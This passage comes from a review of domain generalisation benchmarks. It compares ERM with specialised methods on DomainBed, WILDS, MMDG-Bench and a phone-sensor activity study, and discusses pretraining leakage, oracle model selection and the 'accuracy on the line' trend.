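| MoCo-v2, without labels | Office-Home, average | 43.4 | 57.3 |

Learning new features from art, cartoons and sketches brought no benefit on photos, whereas learning them from the other domains added 31 points on sketches. Training only the last layer usually did relatively better the more the target domain resembled ImageNet. On Office-Home it won by 2.4 points, more than most methods in DomainBed gained over ERM. A method could therefore rank higher just by preserving the pretrained features, without learning anything from the source domains that carries over to the target.

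Yu and colleagues treat the success of last-layer training as evidence that information about the test classes leaked through the labels. But fine-tuning can distort good features even when the target is unfamiliar, which may explain part of this success. The contrast with MoCo-v2 is also unclear, because its features were much weaker on this task and whole-network training therefore had more to improve, whether or not any labels had leaked. Still, the results support the earlier doubts about high scores on photos.

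They recommend comparing methods on networks pretrained without labels, or not pretrained at all. They also recommend testing each trained network on several target domains, which leaves less room for tuning to one of them. In an experiment on NICO++, oracle selection raised average accuracy by 1.26 points over source validation when each target domain could have its own settings. When three domains had to share the same settings, the advantage fell to 0.72 points. On another three domains, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

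### Different shifts, different winners

An average over datasets can hide methods that help with only one kind of shift. OoD-Bench, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, separates two kinds:

- In diversity shift, the target has features that the source domains lack, as when a network trained on photos meets sketches.
- In correlation shift, the same features occur in both, but their relation to the label changes, as colour does in Colored MNIST.

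Ye and colleagues found that different methods did best on the two kinds of shift, and none consistently beat ERM on both. Of the seven datasets in DomainBed's average, only Colored MNIST has a correlation shift by design. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six, the domain changes how the images look but probably not the true relation between image and label. A method designed to remove shortcuts can therefore affect the average mainly through Colored MNIST, where source validation selects networks that use the shortcut.

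WILDS, the benchmark of practical shifts that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, includes the task of predicting the star rating of an Amazon review written by someone who does not appear in the training data. Besides average accuracy, it reports the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so that good results for most people cannot hide bad results for some. Zhu and colleagues list these scores from the official leaderboard, all for the same language network:

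| Method | Average accuracy | 10th-percentile reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.0 | 54.2 |
| CORAL | 71.1 | 52.9 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 52.4 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| LISA (blends training examples) | 70.7 | 54.7 |

ERM had the highest average, and only LISA did better for the 10th-percentile reviewer. LISA's lead there is half a point, which is smaller than the ± 0.8 that the leaderboard reports for ERM's score of 54.2. IRM and CORAL also brought little or no gain on the WILDS camera-trap and tumour tasks, while augmentation designed for the shift improved results.

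### Accuracy on the line

The network's importance in DomainBed fits a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models under a range of shifts and found that target accuracy usually rose with source accuracy along a nearly straight line, like the one used to define effective robustness. Where this holds, the surest way to improve target accuracy is to improve source accuracy, which is what ERM is designed to do.

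Salaudeen and colleagues objected in 2025 that a benchmark with this trend cannot test resistance to spurious correlations. The earlier dog example shows why. The background rule is right for 90% of the source images and the shape rule for 85%. Suppose that several classifiers differ only in how often they use the background instead of the shape.

| Share of images judged by background | Source accuracy | Target accuracy if the background is right 10% of the time | Target accuracy if the background is right 88% of the time |
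|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 88.0% |

When the link between background and class reverses, target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. In the last column, the two rise together only because background still predicts class. A method that stopped relying on background would lose three points there and rank last on the benchmark.

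The trend also depends on which models are compared. Suppose that every classifier uses the background for 20% of the images, the link between background and label reverses in the target, and the classifiers' accuracy on shape ranges from 60% to 85%. Their source accuracy runs from 66% to 86% and their target accuracy from 50% to 70%. Plotted against each other, these accuracies form a perfect rising line, although the shortcut makes every classifier 16 points less accurate in the target than in the source. A rising line is therefore a good reason to doubt that a benchmark rewards removing shortcuts, but it does not prove that the models are free of them. To find out, researchers would have to compare models of similar quality that rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

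### Why pooled training is hard to beat

Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for ERM's strong results. They compare the best classifier that uses only the input with the best one that also uses information about the domain, such as "a pencil sketch" or the age of the person who labelled a sentence. Pooled ERM is meant to learn the first, and ERM trained with the domain information added to the input is meant to learn the second.

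The margin of a prediction is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that

average of (margin × disagreement) ≤ error without domain information − error with it ≤ rate of disagreement,

where disagreement is 1 when the two classifiers predict different labels and 0 otherwise, and the margin is that of the classifier with domain information.

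For example, suppose two groups of people label the same sentence, and each group supplies half of the labels. In the first group, 90% call it positive, and in the second only 20% do. Overall, 55% of the labels are positive, so the pooled classifier always predicts "positive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that is given the group predicts "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second, and is wrong 15% of the time. The two classifiers disagree only on the second group, which supplies half of the labels, and the margin there is 80% − 20% = 60%. The lower bound is therefore 30 points, which equals the difference in error, and the upper bound is 50 points.

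If the second group called the sentence positive in 60% of cases instead, both classifiers would always predict "positive". Knowing the group would then not reduce the error, even though the groups still differ. Domain information reduces the lowest possible error only when it changes the best prediction, as it can under concept shift (which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift).

On PACS, a picture of a dog has the label "dog" whatever its style, so one classifier can be the best for every domain. A sufficiently flexible network therefore gains nothing from information about the style, although a less flexible one may. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on frozen features from large pretrained networks. The table gives average target accuracy on PACS in per cent.

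| Pretrained network | Pooled ERM | ERM with a description of the style |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 |

As the theory predicts, the benefit was smaller with the larger networks. The table also shows that PACS is now of little use for comparing methods. A linear classifier on the large CLIP model misclassifies only 1.4% of the images, and CLIP's pretraining data may have included many similar artworks.

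Domain information helped much more with a set of sentences whose labels vary from person to person. Pooled ERM reached 49.1%, and IRM, group DRO and CORAL did no better because they use domain labels only during training. Adding each labeller's profile to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%, a surprisingly large effect for details such as age and where someone grew up. If some of the same people labelled both training and test sentences, the model could also have used detailed profiles to identify individual labellers.

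On the Amazon reviews, giving the network 20 other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. This requires unlabelled text from the target domain at prediction time, which the usual domain generalisation tests do not allow.

The theory explains only part of ERM's success. It describes the best classifiers possible with unlimited data, and it assumes that new domains come from the same population as the training domains. It leaves open whether ERM finds the best classifier from three source domains, and whether a penalty could help it get closer. The theory does show that knowing the domain at test time helps little on datasets like PACS, so researchers who want to study its value need tasks where the right answer depends on the domain.

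### Two benchmarks from 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the DomainBed approach to networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. For each method, the researchers tried the default settings and 10 random alternatives, chose the best by source validation, and retrained it with two more random seeds. The table shows average target accuracy in per cent for ERM and two of the specialised methods. The last column is for networks trained on the target domain itself.

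| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video, sound, motion) | 63.02 | 67.51 | 67.34 | 74.54 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (same inputs) | 67.89 | 70.17 | 71.30 | 91.67 |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.90 | 78.23 | 69.14 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.63 | 66.60 | 62.34 | 75.22 |

Dong and colleagues' results favour specialised methods more than their conclusion does, which is that these methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. MOOSA, which trains the network to reconstruct one kind of input from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles, beat ERM by 8.3 points on motor faults. It also beat ERM on all ten average accuracies they report for training on several source domains, by 3.5 points on average. CMRF and JAT beat ERM on all ten as well. The ten comparisons are not independent, since eight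 use the same two datasets with different combinations of inputs, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be chance.

Their other main finding, that no method was best everywhere, is better supported. MBCD ranked first on kitchen actions with video and sound but last on motor faults. The methods also remained far behind networks trained on the target.

The results may differ from DomainBed's partly because these methods do more than look for features shared across domains. Several of them stop one kind of input from dominating the others, which could improve accuracy on familiar data too. Plain ERM does not always make good use of extra inputs. On the actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, it scored 68.93% with video and sound, but 67.89% when motion data was added.

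Napoli and Borin ran an even larger comparison in September 2026, with 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They tested thirteen training objectives, including CORAL, group DRO, V-REx, Fishr and ERM++, on four types of network. The target was a different dataset in one set of tests and a different position of the phone on the body in the other.

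No objective beat ERM by a statistically significant margin overall in either set. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points on new datasets. Across all the settings tested, ERM++ beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs, while CORAL did so in 40.6% and V-REx in 33.6%. CORAL's small lead in DomainBed therefore did not carry over to this kind of data.

Changing the network itself worked better. Dynamic Domain Generalization (DDG), which combines several learned filters differently for each input, raised average accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points, a significant gain. The best combination, DDG with ERM++, was 2.9 points better than plain ERM. For new phone positions, combining these two with a form of pretraining that uses no labels gave a gain of 4.9 points.

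The gains of the best combinations are probably somewhat inflated, because Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations by target accuracy, even though they chose the settings within each one by source validation. This is the same selection effect as picking the best of many settings in the earlier example. The evidence for DDG is stronger because all ten leading combinations on new datasets included it, and it also helped by itself.

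They also measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing checkpoints with source validation, saving a checkpoint of each network every 100 training steps. For combinations that changed the objective, the starting weights and the network together, source validation achieved only 53% of the gain available from choosing checkpoints by target accuracy when the targets were new datasets, and 26% when they were new phone positions. No selection rule could recover all of the missing gain, because the best of 100 checkpoints is partly best by luck. Even so, better selection could matter as much as a better objective.

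### StableNet's absence

DomainBed, MMDG-Bench and the activity-recognition study do not include StableNet, and Zhu and colleagues did not include it in their main experiments. Its broadest comparison with other methods under shared rules is still the one on NICO++, which some of StableNet's developers ran.

DomainBed does include RSC, the strongest competitor in several of StableNet's original tests. In Zhang and colleagues' classic PACS test, which used a ResNet-18, RSC beat plain training (ERM) by 5.3 points and StableNet beat it by 4.8. In DomainBed, with a ResNet-50 and equal tuning, RSC scored 0.3 points below ERM on the same dataset. StableNet's lead on PACS might also shrink, since it beat ERM by only about one point in the standard NICO++ test. DomainBed can't show how StableNet would handle misleading backgrounds, where its NICO++ results were better, because the suite's only dataset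 with a built-in shortcut is Colored MNIST.
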